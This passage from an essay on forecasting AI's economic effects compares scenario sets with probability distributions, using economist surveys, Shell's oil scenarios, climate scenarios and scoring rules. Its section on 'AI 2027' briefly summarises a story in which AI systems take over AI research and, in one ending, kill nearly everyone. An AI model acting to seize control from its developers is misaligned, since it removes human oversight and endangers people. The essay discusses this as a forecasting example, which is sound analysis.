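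### Reasons to doubt the small share

Growth depended so little on the scenario partly because the scenarios and the growth forecast cover different dates. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the growth forecast labelled 2030 is an average for 2025 to 2029. Even if the rapid scenario came true, some of its most powerful systems might arrive after 2029. Companies would also need time to put them to use, as factories did with electric motors. The scenarios could therefore lead to similar growth through 2029 and very different growth in the 2030s.

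The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and don't specify how much progress follows over the next two decades. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part explains that they expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress before then was moderate or rapid. In a similar survey in February 2026, the same person forecast growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, whereas the median superforecaster in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 2.5 per cent in the late 2040s.

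Much of that gap is probably disagreement about what AI will be able to do after 2030. But because the gap appears in either scenario, the method counts it as disagreement about economic effects. This weakens the reply to Cunningham more for 2050 than for 2030. Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from its adoption over such a long period, because AI that could start and run companies would speed up adoption.

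The share is also small because Karger and colleagues defined their scenarios by AI's abilities, which left respondents free to assume that regulation or social norms would delay its use. Scenarios defined by economic effects would give a much larger share. If growth were normally distributed and we divided it into three equally likely bands, about 79 per cent of the variance would lie between the bands, but only because of how we had defined them, not because of anything we had learned about AI. The survey therefore shows that these economists, given this description of AI in 2030, still did not know what growth to expect. It does not show that every set of scenarios is uninformative about growth.

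Depending on the question, 11 to 21 per cent of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, meaning that the underlying answers did not fit together, and Karger and colleagues left them out. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens and 3 per cent overall. Expected growth without rapid progress must then be 1 per cent, since 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The difference between the scenarios alone gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5² = 6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. If the economist's overall forecast has a smaller standard deviation than this, the answers are incoherent.

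If the same economist also gives an 80 per cent chance that growth will be between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent, the standard deviation should be only about 1.2. No distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios can reconcile these answers, so the economist drops out of the analysis. But the scenario matters a great deal to this economist's forecast, and leaving out such people would make the between-scenario share too small. We can't be sure that the share is too small, because a very wide forecast for the rapid scenario can also make the answers incoherent, and people who gave one may have seen little difference between the scenarios.

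Bundling abilities together may have the same effect. If one economist imagined the rapid scenario with excellent robots and another with hardly any, their growth forecasts would differ because of AI, but the method would attribute the difference to economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small. According to the written explanations, people who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Because these departures were similar, they probably explain little of the disagreement between economists. They do mean, however, that some forecasts for the "rapid" scenario were really for a mixed outcome.

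Even a perfect calculation would describe only what economists believe, and the economy may behave differently. The result depends most on their belief that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. With the other figures unchanged, rapid progress would have to add about 4.2 points for the scenarios to account for half of the variance. Changing the probability of rapid progress would matter much less. With the same growth forecasts and spread within each scenario, and the slow and moderate scenarios still combined, no probability would raise the between-scenario share above 8 per cent.

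Karger and colleagues report that economists expected such a small effect because of the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. History supports the first reason. But Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The researchers also capped growth at 10 per cent in the pooled distributions to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 32 per cent would have lost most of its influence.

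The respondents may not have been typical either. Bayesian Investor notes that the list of AI industry professionals to invite had 2,209 entries, some duplicated, and that only 30 people from the industry took part. Those in the industry who expected the largest effects may have been too busy to spend eight hours on a survey. This would not directly affect the economists' results, but it makes the AI experts' forecasts a poor guide to opinion inside AI companies.

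### Outcomes that depend more on the scenario

For some outcomes, economists' median forecasts did change a great deal with the scenario. The table gives their forecasts for 2030.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Median household income | $83,046 | $85,000 | $87,000 |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
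| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The last two outcomes roughly triple between the slow and rapid scenarios. They probably respond more because better AI leads fairly directly to more use of AI, while unemployment also depends on interest rates, demography, government policy and much else. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power station might therefore learn more from these scenarios than a finance minister forecasting tax revenue.

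The published calculation covers neither of these outcomes, so we do not know how much of their variance lies between the scenarios. For work hours, the scenario medians have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. If the typical spread within each scenario were also 5.2 points, differences between scenarios would account for half of the variance. If it were 15 points, which is possible for a technology so new, they would account for about 11 per cent.

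Economists' uncertainty also depends on the scenario. Their pooled forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 had a standard deviation of 1.98 points assuming rapid progress, compared with 1.36 points for the slow and moderate scenarios together. Someone who learns that progress will be rapid should therefore become less sure about growth. This is consistent with the law of total variance, which uses the average of the variances across scenarios, because the rapid scenario has a weight of only 14 per cent in that average.

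The rapid scenario accounts for little of the variance, but it matters to anyone more worried about extremes than about the average error. Suppose we treat the pooled forecasts as normal curves, centred on 3.4 per cent growth with rapid progress and 2.3 per cent without it. The chance of growth above 5 per cent is then about 21 per cent in the rapid scenario and 2.5 per cent otherwise. Multiplying each chance by the probability of its scenario gives 0.14 × 0.21 ≈ 0.029 and 0.86 × 0.025 ≈ 0.022. The rapid scenario thus contributes more than half of the total chance of growth above 5 per cent.

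The same is true of bad outcomes. About 62 per cent of American adults were in the labour force in early 2026. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 55 per cent in 2050, but the pooled forecasts in Karger and colleagues' study gave about a one-in-seven chance of a figure below 45 per cent. In that case, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce, and a government that had prepared only for the median would have planned for far too few of them.

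## When does a short list of scenarios serve its users well?

Many planners use scenarios to change how managers think or to find out how a plan might fail, and never ask which scenario will come true or how likely it is. Overlap between scenarios does little harm to either use.

### Shell's oil scenarios

Pierre Wack, who directed the work on Shell's business environment from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that companies should stop searching for better forecasts. Forecasts usually assume that the future will resemble the present, so they fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. Wack wanted to change how managers picture the world, because they consider only the choices that fit that picture.

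Wack's first attempt at scenarios failed. His team at Shell's French subsidiary combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and French oil policy, to get four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers had no basis for choosing between them. Wack concluded that planners should first separate what events have already determined from what is still open. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people downstream know that high water is coming and roughly when it will arrive.

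The team studied each oil-exporting country and found that none had both large reserves and a use for all the money it could earn. Saudi Arabia could have pumped far more, but would have had to leave the proceeds in the bank while inflation reduced their value. The team therefore expected producers to hold back oil and raise prices.

In September 1972, Shell's scenario team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B family, there was enough oil. The team included the B scenarios largely to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. One of them, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge discoveries everywhere, exporters willing to sell whatever buyers wanted, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30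 per cent chance of yielding the necessary reserves. The chance that even three independent provinces would all do so is 0.3³, or about 2.7 per cent.

A reader who treated the six scenarios as equally likely would have given the B family a probability of one half, although Wack considered the A family much more likely. Because "three miracles" was so improbable, it worked well as a lesson in why the managers' expectations were unrealistic.

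The 1973 set dropped the B family and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Wack thought both were illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The team also described two ways governments could respond: relying on markets or intervening. Wack expected West Germany to lean towards markets and France towards intervention, but no country to follow either path exclusively. Shell's national companies could use this pair because they didn't have to choose one response for the whole world.

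Shell's experience is weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests. Wack himself is the main source for his success, and by his account no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The oil embargo of October 1973 persuaded many of the remaining managers. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), the method became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's planning system. strategy+business concludes that most companies find it hard to turn scenarios into decisions.

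Shell's 1973 scenarios were valuable largely because they relied on a correct forecast. Wack's team was by then certain that oil prices would rise steeply, and it built the main scenarios around that rise, leaving open its timing, its size and the response. If the forecast had been wrong, exploring how governments might respond would have helped Shell much less. The claim in a 2013 Harvard Business Review article that such planning "has never really been about predicting the future" is therefore only partly true of the 1973 set.

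### Three sets of AI scenarios

Governments and research groups now use similar methods for AI. The table compares three recent sets.

| Publisher | Scenarios for AI | Mutually exclusive? | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science, 2026 | Five, built from six uncertainties | No; the office expects a mixture | No; outside the project's scope |
| Centre for Future Generations (CFG), 2025 | Five, with two endings each | No such claim; some share their early years | No; CFG considered them and decided against |
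| OECD, 2026 | Four, with eight variants | No; one can follow another | No; the authors thought the future too uncertain |

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes two scenarios in which AI's abilities improve slowly. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and the economy gains little. In "Open Frontier", many adopt it and a considerable number of workers lose their jobs. The office separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. A list ordered only from slow to rapid AI progress would have hidden that distinction.

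Every scenario in the set assumes that the British government does nothing new. An earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), called such inaction implausible and explained that it deliberately left out any largely benign future. These choices help an official test a policy, because the official needs to see what happens without it and learns more from difficult conditions. They would badly mislead anyone who read the list as a forecast, since every future on it would look troubled.

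*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, makes a similar choice. It groups its scenarios by whether AI automates its own research and whether one developer dominates. The scenarios draw on nine yes-or-no questions, whose answers can be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways. CFG removed combinations that seemed inconsistent or implausible, and also some that seemed less relevant to policy. For instance, it left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, and noted that this was not because they were unlikely. The probabilities of the remaining scenarios would therefore add up to less than 100 per cent.

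*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the OECD's four main scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is about human level. The main scenarios assume that these abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another, and the variants show some ways that assumption could fail. In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of the continued-progress scenario, AI reaches level 4 in language and problem solving but stays at level 2 in physical manipulation.

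This variant may already be the most useful part of the set. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but AI's Navier–Stokes solution went well beyond what the 2025 systems could do. Robots have advanced much less. A government that tested its plans only against the four main scenarios would have missed how far robotics could fall behind AI's other abilities.

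All three publishers declined to give probabilities, but readers can still find hints about which outcomes are likely. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted expected abilities in line with slowing or continued progress, though all thought a wide range was plausible. The British office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. These remarks are useful but harder to check than probabilities.

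Some readers have used the sets as their publishers intended. The British office reports that government departments used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) presents the new ones for the same purpose. The Northlines told its readers that all four OECD scenarios were plausible. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These few examples, some from the publishers, cannot show that the scenarios improved any decision.

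The three sets are also less independent than they look. Hobbs and Docherty advised CFG on its scenarios, and CFG cites the first British set as support for its method. If all three omit a possibility, that is little reason to ignore it.

### The climate dispute

Climate researchers argued over whether scenarios should have probabilities well before AI researchers did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions and called them all equally sound. Its next assessment combined them with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

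The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 to publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers would respond very differently to 5.8°C of warming depending on whether it was likely or almost impossible, and that without guidance they would have to guess how likely it was. He showed that the apparent chance of severe warming depended on which scenarios and climate models one combined. He thought the experts who had studied emissions should estimate the probabilities, however roughly, instead of leaving this to readers who knew less.

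Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that July. Natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated experiments or measured frequencies, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to measure how often each scenario occurs. Emissions depend on political and economic choices that people have not yet made, and may make partly in response to the scenarios. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities based on expert judgment would hide this uncertainty by seeming more precise than they were.

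Their point about choices is a good one, but others supplied the missing probabilities. Later that month, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming, calculated by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers and journalists often presented a later, very high emissions pathway as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

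Granger Morgan and David Keith took Schneider's criticism further in 2008. They argued that scenarios meant to widen people's view of the future could narrow it, because vivid stories make people overconfident. They proposed projections designed for particular decisions, with scenarios that covered a range of outcomes instead of single paths.

*Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making at Morgan's university, identifies a better argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios than the IPCC's authors had used. An emissions scenario is an exact path through many dimensions, such as population, income and energy use, so the chance that the world will follow it is zero. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assigning a probability to a region around the path instead.

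The dispute matters most when the size of a response depends on how likely each scenario is. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall has to weigh the cost of another half metre against the chance of needing it. If the IPCC gives no probabilities, the engineer has to assume some.

### Finding the scenarios in which a plan fails

Robust decision making avoids part of this dispute by leaving probabilities until late in the analysis. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Benjamin Bryant and Lempert explained how to turn those conditions into scenarios, a step they call scenario discovery.

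Suppose a regional government is considering a programme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Analysts first define failure, for example as more than a third of the workers still being unemployed after two years. They then build a computer model and list its uncertain inputs, including the speed of office automation, the growth of other jobs and the share of workers who finish the programme. They run the model for 1,000 combinations of these inputs, without deciding how likely each one is.

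Suppose the programme fails in 200 of the 1,000 simulated futures. A search algorithm now looks for a simple region that contains many failures and few successes. It might find that 180 futures combine rapid automation with slow growth in other jobs, and that the programme fails in 150 of them. Bryant and Lempert judge such a region partly by two measures:

coverage = failures in the region / all failures = 150/200 = 75 per cent,

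density = failures in the region / all futures in the region = 150/180 ≈ 83 per cent.

They also prefer regions that depend on only a few inputs, because these are easier to understand. Here the region depends on two, so analysts can call the scenario "jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive". Unlike the four-way square, the method gives a reason for choosing these two inputs: they best predict whether the plan will fail.

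The analysts then look for a better plan. Suppose that a larger programme would leave the region £50 million better off than the original one in this scenario, but £10 million worse off in every other future. If p is the probability of the scenario, the two programmes are equally good on average when

50p = 10(1 − p), so p = 1/6 ≈ 17 per cent.

Officials only need to judge whether the scenario is more or less likely than one in six, not estimate its exact probability. They can sensibly ask for a probability because the future must fall either inside the region the scenario covers or outside it.

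The region contains 180 of the 1,000 simulated futures, but this doesn't mean that its probability is 18 per cent. The analysts chose the ranges of the inputs, and wider ranges would have given a different count. Density also depends on those ranges. Bryant and Lempert provide statistical tests to check whether a region is just a chance pattern in the simulations, but no test can detect an important influence that the model leaves out.

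Bryant and Lempert demonstrated the method on a proposal that renewable sources supply a quarter of American electricity and motor fuel by 2025, looking for conditions that would make it expensive. Analysts know a good deal about the cost of fuels and power stations but much less about how advanced AI would change employment, so a thousand simulations of the retraining programme could all rest on the same bad assumption. The method would still help officials by making them define failure and state which assumptions matter.

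### One detailed story

Another approach is to write a single story in much more detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI development almost month by month until AI systems take over most AI research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which developers slow down to regain control and another in which they race on and AI kills nearly everyone.

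The scenario was written one period at a time, by asking what would plausibly happen next. It also drew on extrapolated trends, expert comments and role-playing exercises. This method is closer to Kahn's original step-by-step scenarios than to a set of end states. Each step has to follow from the last, so a writer who expects a powerful AI system to appear must also explain who pays for its chips and how rivals respond.

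A detailed story can also reveal an assumption its author had not noticed. Someone might believe that power will pass quickly and peacefully from people to AI systems, then find that they cannot describe how this would happen. A single story can include a mixed outcome, such as programmers losing work while robots still struggle with housework, because its author does not have to give the whole future one label. CFG, whose set has many branches, took early ideas about which influences to track from Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI.

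Even a carefully written story is very unlikely to come true in full. If it has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the previous ones, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. When it was published, *AI 2027* presented 2027 as the single most likely year for the decisive advances, but gave them a better than even chance of coming later. A reader could easily miss that distinction, since the year is in the title.

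Some forecasters object to using detailed stories at all. They argue that the range of possible futures widens and becomes harder to map with time, and worry that a detailed story suggests more confidence than its author has. Defenders reply that one can write a story without believing that the future follows a clear path, and that people often reason better about a specific case. These views are compatible if the author also shows the range of possibilities. The US National Hurricane Center draws a widening cone for the possible track of a storm, and a forecaster could similarly publish a story about AI as one path through a stated range of dates and outcomes. The further ahead the story goes, the less its details should influence a decision.

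### Where separate scenarios fit

Discrete scenarios suit a subject that has a real threshold. Water just below the top of a flood wall does little damage, but slightly more can flood a town, so "the wall holds" and "the water comes over" are natural categories. One of CFG's yes-or-no questions is whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster. That cutoff could mark a real threshold if such a speed-up started a self-reinforcing cycle, because the futures above and below it might then differ greatly. The cutoff would be arbitrary if progress became faster by degrees, since a speed-up of 2.9 times would have much the same effects as one of 3.1.

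Scenarios also work well when outcomes fall into separate clusters. Suppose economic growth is equally likely to belong to a cluster around 2 per cent a year or one around 10 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The between-scenario variance is 4² = 16 and the within-scenario variance is 1, so about 94 per cent of the total variance lies between the scenarios, compared with about 5 per cent in the economists' forecasts for 2030. The average forecast of 6 per cent would be an outcome that almost nobody expected, so two scenarios would be much more informative. They would also describe individual sectors well if most sectors moved together, as the common-factor argument implies.

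A single yes-or-no event is even simpler. Either Congress passes a given bill by the end of 2027 or it does not, so the two scenarios cover every outcome and cannot both happen. This holds only if the forecaster keeps the event separate from its expected consequences, such as AI companies moving abroad, because those may not follow.

Finally, a short list can be enough when a decision-maker has only a few options, even if the future varies continuously. The officials choosing between two retraining programmes could divide the possible futures into two groups, according to which programme would work better. If they could spend any amount up to £1 billion, they would need to know how many workers might need retraining and how likely each number was.

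## What do probability distributions offer instead, and what do they cost?

Officials deciding how much to spend on retraining need a distributional forecast, which gives probabilities over the whole range of a measurable quantity. They first have to define exactly what they want to forecast, such as the number of former office workers in the region who will be looking for work in March 2030, as measured by a named official survey. That way, nobody has to decide afterwards which of several scenarios came closest.

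A forecaster usually describes the range with three percentiles. The outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below the 10th percentile, an even chance of falling below the 50th (the median), and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the 90th. Suppose the three numbers are 4,000, 10,000 and 30,000 workers. If an unused training place wastes £1,000 and a missing one costs the region £9,000, the officials should keep adding places until the chance that someone will need the next one falls to one in ten, which happens at the 90th percentile, or 30,000 places. They could not have worked this out from scenarios labelled "few", "some" and "many" job losses without adding numbers and probabilities.

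### From three answers to a curve

Before giving any numbers, forecasters can list everything that might make the outcome high, then everything that might make it low. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Granger Morgan recommends such lists instead of a few detailed stories.

The next step is to fit a curve to the answers. For annual growth with rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues typically gave a 10th percentile of 1.2 per cent, a median of 3.3 per cent and a 90th percentile of 5.5 per cent. The median is almost halfway between the other two, so a normal curve fits well. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal curve are about 2.56 standard deviations apart, which makes the standard deviation (5.5 − 1.2)/2.56 ≈ 1.68 percentage points. Other forecasts are lopsided, such as the retraining forecast, which extends much further above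 its median than below it. In such cases, analysts often fit a normal curve to the logarithm of the quantity.

Three percentiles barely constrain the probability of extreme outcomes, which depends largely on the curve fitted to them. The normal curve gives growth above 10 per cent a chance of about 1 in 30,000. A logistic curve, which has a similar bell shape but slightly fatter tails, can match the same 10th and 90th percentiles and gives it a chance of about 1 in 900. The economists' three answers don't show which curve is right, so it is better to ask them directly for the probability of explosive growth.

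### Three well-chosen points

Sometimes it is more convenient to work with three points than with a whole curve. Swanson's rule gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For the economists' growth forecasts, the mean is

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 3.3 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 3.33,

and the variance is

0.3 × (1.2 − 3.33)² + 0.4 × (3.3 − 3.33)² + 0.3 × (5.5 − 3.33)² ≈ 2.77.

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.67, almost the same as the 1.68 of the fitted curve.

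In *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, Keefer and Bodily (1983) tested this rule and many others on 78 curves whose true means and variances they could calculate. Some of the curves were symmetrical and others were very lopsided. They assumed the forecaster supplied each point correctly. The table gives the average size of the error for four of the rules.

| Points used | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
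|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, weighted 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185 | 0.02% | 0.46% |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.05% | 2.7% |
| 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, weighted equally | 0.75% | 21.5% |
| Lowest possible, most likely and highest possible values, joined in a triangle | 95.5% | 1,040% |

Swanson's three points did better than five equally weighted ones, which give too little weight to the ends of the range. The triangular distribution also uses three points, but it greatly overstates the probability of the extremes. On one test curve, the quantity ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.03. The triangular distribution extended to 1 and gave an average of 0.34.

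A scenario set with a worst, a likely and a best case resembles the triangle if readers treat the extreme cases as serious possibilities. So the problem is how the scenarios are specified, not that there are three of them. Scenario writers usually choose cases that are plausible and clearly different, without saying where each falls in the distribution or how much weight it should have.

Swanson's rule is also less accurate for strongly skewed curves. In Keefer and Bodily's tests, it underestimated the variance by 20 per cent when the 90th percentile was about 1.9 times the median, and by 60 per cent when that ratio was about 3.6. The retraining forecast has a ratio of three, so the rule would suit it poorly. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* tests a wider range of shapes and proposes better three-point rules for particular types of curve. But no general rule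 is reliable if a decision depends on one threshold, such as the top of a flood wall, because the three points may all miss it.

### Combining forecasters

Two common ways of combining several forecasters' probability distributions can give very different results. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2 per cent and another expects 6 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. We can average their percentiles or average the probabilities they give to each possible outcome.

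| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of growth between 3 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 0.7% | 2% | 3.3% | 16% |
| Second economist | 4.7% | 6% | 7.3% | 16% |
| Average of percentiles | 2.7% | 4% | 5.3% | 68% |
| Average of probabilities | 1.2% | 4% | 6.8% | 16% |

Averaging the percentiles gives a single peak at 4 per cent, a result that both economists thought unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) gives the variance of the combined distribution as the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. This is the law of total variance again, with forecasters in place of scenarios, and here it gives 1 + 2² = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

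The same difference probably explains part of a gap in the survey of economists. Their typical percentiles imply a standard deviation of 1.67 points for growth with rapid AI progress, but Karger and colleagues got 1.98 points when they pooled the economists' distributions. The pooled figure also includes the economists' disagreement about where the middle of the distribution is.

The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to average forecasters' probabilities or their percentiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) used growth and inflation forecasts from the long-running American Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that averaging percentiles did better. One reason to expect this is that if every forecaster's ranges are about right, averaging their probabilities produces a range that is too wide. But *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*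 (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that averaged percentiles were often overconfident. In 28 of the studies, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged percentiles were statistically accurate.

The two results need not conflict, since professional forecasters get new figures for growth and inflation every few months and can learn from their mistakes. People forecasting AI's effects in 2050 don't get that feedback, so averaging probabilities seems safer for them. Wu and Griffin instead use a combined forecast's track record to correct it. This helped most when the original forecast was badly calibrated, but it can't be done without a track record.

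Publishing each expert's curve is better still, because an average hides whether the experts are split into two camps or share the same uncertainty. Morgan found that climate panels' consensus judgements were often narrower than the ranges experts gave when interviewed alone, and advised panels to question each member before the group meets.

### Scoring a curve

Once the outcome is known, we can score each percentile with the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for a percentile, y is the outcome, and τ is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile, the penalty is

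τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

The penalty for a 90th percentile forecast is therefore 0.9 if the outcome is one point above it and 0.1 if the outcome is one point below it. The officials choosing the number of training places faced costs in the same ratio, and their best choice was the 90th percentile. Forecasters likewise expect the smallest penalty when they report the percentile they actually believe.

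Suppose growth turns out to be 4 per cent. The economists' percentiles of 1.2, 3.3 and 5.5 earn a total penalty of

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.78.

A more confident rival who gave 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 gets

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.81.

The rival forecast scores slightly worse, despite having the same median. If growth were 3.5 per cent, the rival would score 0.16 against 0.53, where lower is better. At 6 per cent it would score 3.81 against 2.28. A narrow range improves the score only if the outcome falls inside it or very close to it, so over many questions the score favours forecasters who are as precise as their knowledge allows.

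The continuous ranked probability score scores the whole curve by taking twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the size of the error, so Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) used it in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* to compare curves, scenarios and single numbers on one scale.

### Quantities that move together

Separate probability distributions for two quantities do not show how likely both are to be high at once. Suppose a finance ministry faces two costs from automation, lost income tax and extra unemployment benefits, each with a standard deviation of £10 billion. If the two are unrelated, their total has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ £14 billion. If they always rise and fall together, the standard deviation is £20 billion. A ministry that wrongly treated them as unrelated would set aside too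 little for a bad year.

A joint forecast gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes. Keefer and Bodily describe one way to build it, as a tree of conditional forecasts. The forecaster might first give three percentiles for the share of paid programming that AI will do in 2030. Then, assuming each of those values in turn, the forecaster gives three percentiles for the share of American homes with a robot that does housework. If AI does a great deal of the programming, those percentiles might be 1, 5 and 20 per cent. Swanson's rule gives the high value for programming and the low value for robots a weight of 0.3 each, so the branch that combines them has a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That branch, in which software progresses rapidly and robotics slowly, is one of nine outcomes in the forecast.

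The work grows quickly with the number of quantities. By Keefer and Bodily's count, a full tree for six related quantities needs 729 answers, and a shortcut that considers them two at a time still needs 138. AI may make this practical. Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though it isn't yet known whether they are as good at conditional ones.

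Conditional forecasts are easier to check if the condition is a range of a measured quantity instead of a scenario. For example, forecasters could predict cybercrime losses separately for cases where AI assists with less than 10 per cent of work hours, 10 to 25 per cent, or more than 25 per cent. Exactly one of these conditions will come true, so forecasters can always score one of the three predictions, but they won't learn whether the other two were any good.

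### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give ranges they are 98 per cent sure contain the truth, the truth should fall outside about 2 per cent of them. Morgan summarises 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which ranges were generally too narrow, and shows that experts are overconfident too. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the outcome, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Non-experts did worse, even those who were good with numbers.

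Asking for less extreme percentiles helps a little. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80 per cent ranges because these tend to be less overconfident. A more thorough remedy is to base the range on past forecast errors instead of forecasters' confidence. If the errors in past five-year forecasts of electricity sales have a standard deviation of 8 per cent, and the new forecast is 4,000 units, the standard deviation is 320 units. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution are then about 3,590 and 4,410 units.

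Kaack and colleagues tested this method on the US Energy Information Administration's annual outlook, which gives a main projection and several alternative scenarios. They used past forecast errors to build error ranges for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and coal production, and checked them against the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. On average, the range between the lowest and highest scenarios contained only 14 per cent of the actual values. A normal curve based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios.

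The comparison is a little unfair to the scenarios, because the agency designed them to show how its projection responds to particular assumptions and never said how likely the future was to fall between them. Kaack and colleagues had to give them equal weights to score them. But a reader who wanted to gauge the uncertainty would have found little besides the scenarios in the outlook, and would have come away far too confident.

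The energy agency's record covers more than thirty years but contains only about thirty outlooks. AI forecasters have no comparable record. Past errors are also a good guide only if future errors are about as large, and a new general-purpose technology is an obvious reason they might not be.

### What a curve leaves out

A distribution covers only what someone has chosen to measure. A forecaster in 1920 could have given accurate percentiles for American national income and still missed the extra work that washing machines brought housewives, because national income excludes unpaid work.

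In *NEEDED*, a lecture on energy and climate forecasting, Morgan suggests that analysts sometimes work backwards, first asking which outcomes people would care about most and then what would have to happen to bring them about. Stories are useful here because they can draw attention to an effect before anyone has a statistic for it. Kaack and colleagues also recommend publishing scenarios alongside probability distributions, because scenarios help readers understand and compare the assumptions behind a projection.

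Distributions are also harder to explain than stories. A minister can repeat "AI transforms the economy" from memory, but can't do the same with a curve. The minister may also mistake the 90th percentile for the highest possible value. Forecasters have reasons to avoid ranges too. According to Harvard Gazette's *Putting the ‘estimate’ back in estimates*, Morgan thinks precise forecasts are more persuasive in arguments and that many forecasters believe the public cannot handle uncertainty. He disagrees, pointing out that people already use weather forecasts and betting odds. His reply is fair for forecasts of a single quantity, but few people have practice with a joint forecast of six quantities.

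### When almost everyone errs in the same direction

Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that forecasters do not share. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared error of 2 points and an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected squared error of one forecaster is 2² + 3² = 13. For the average of 100 forecasters, it is 2² + 3²/100 = 4.09, and adding more forecasters would never bring it below 4.

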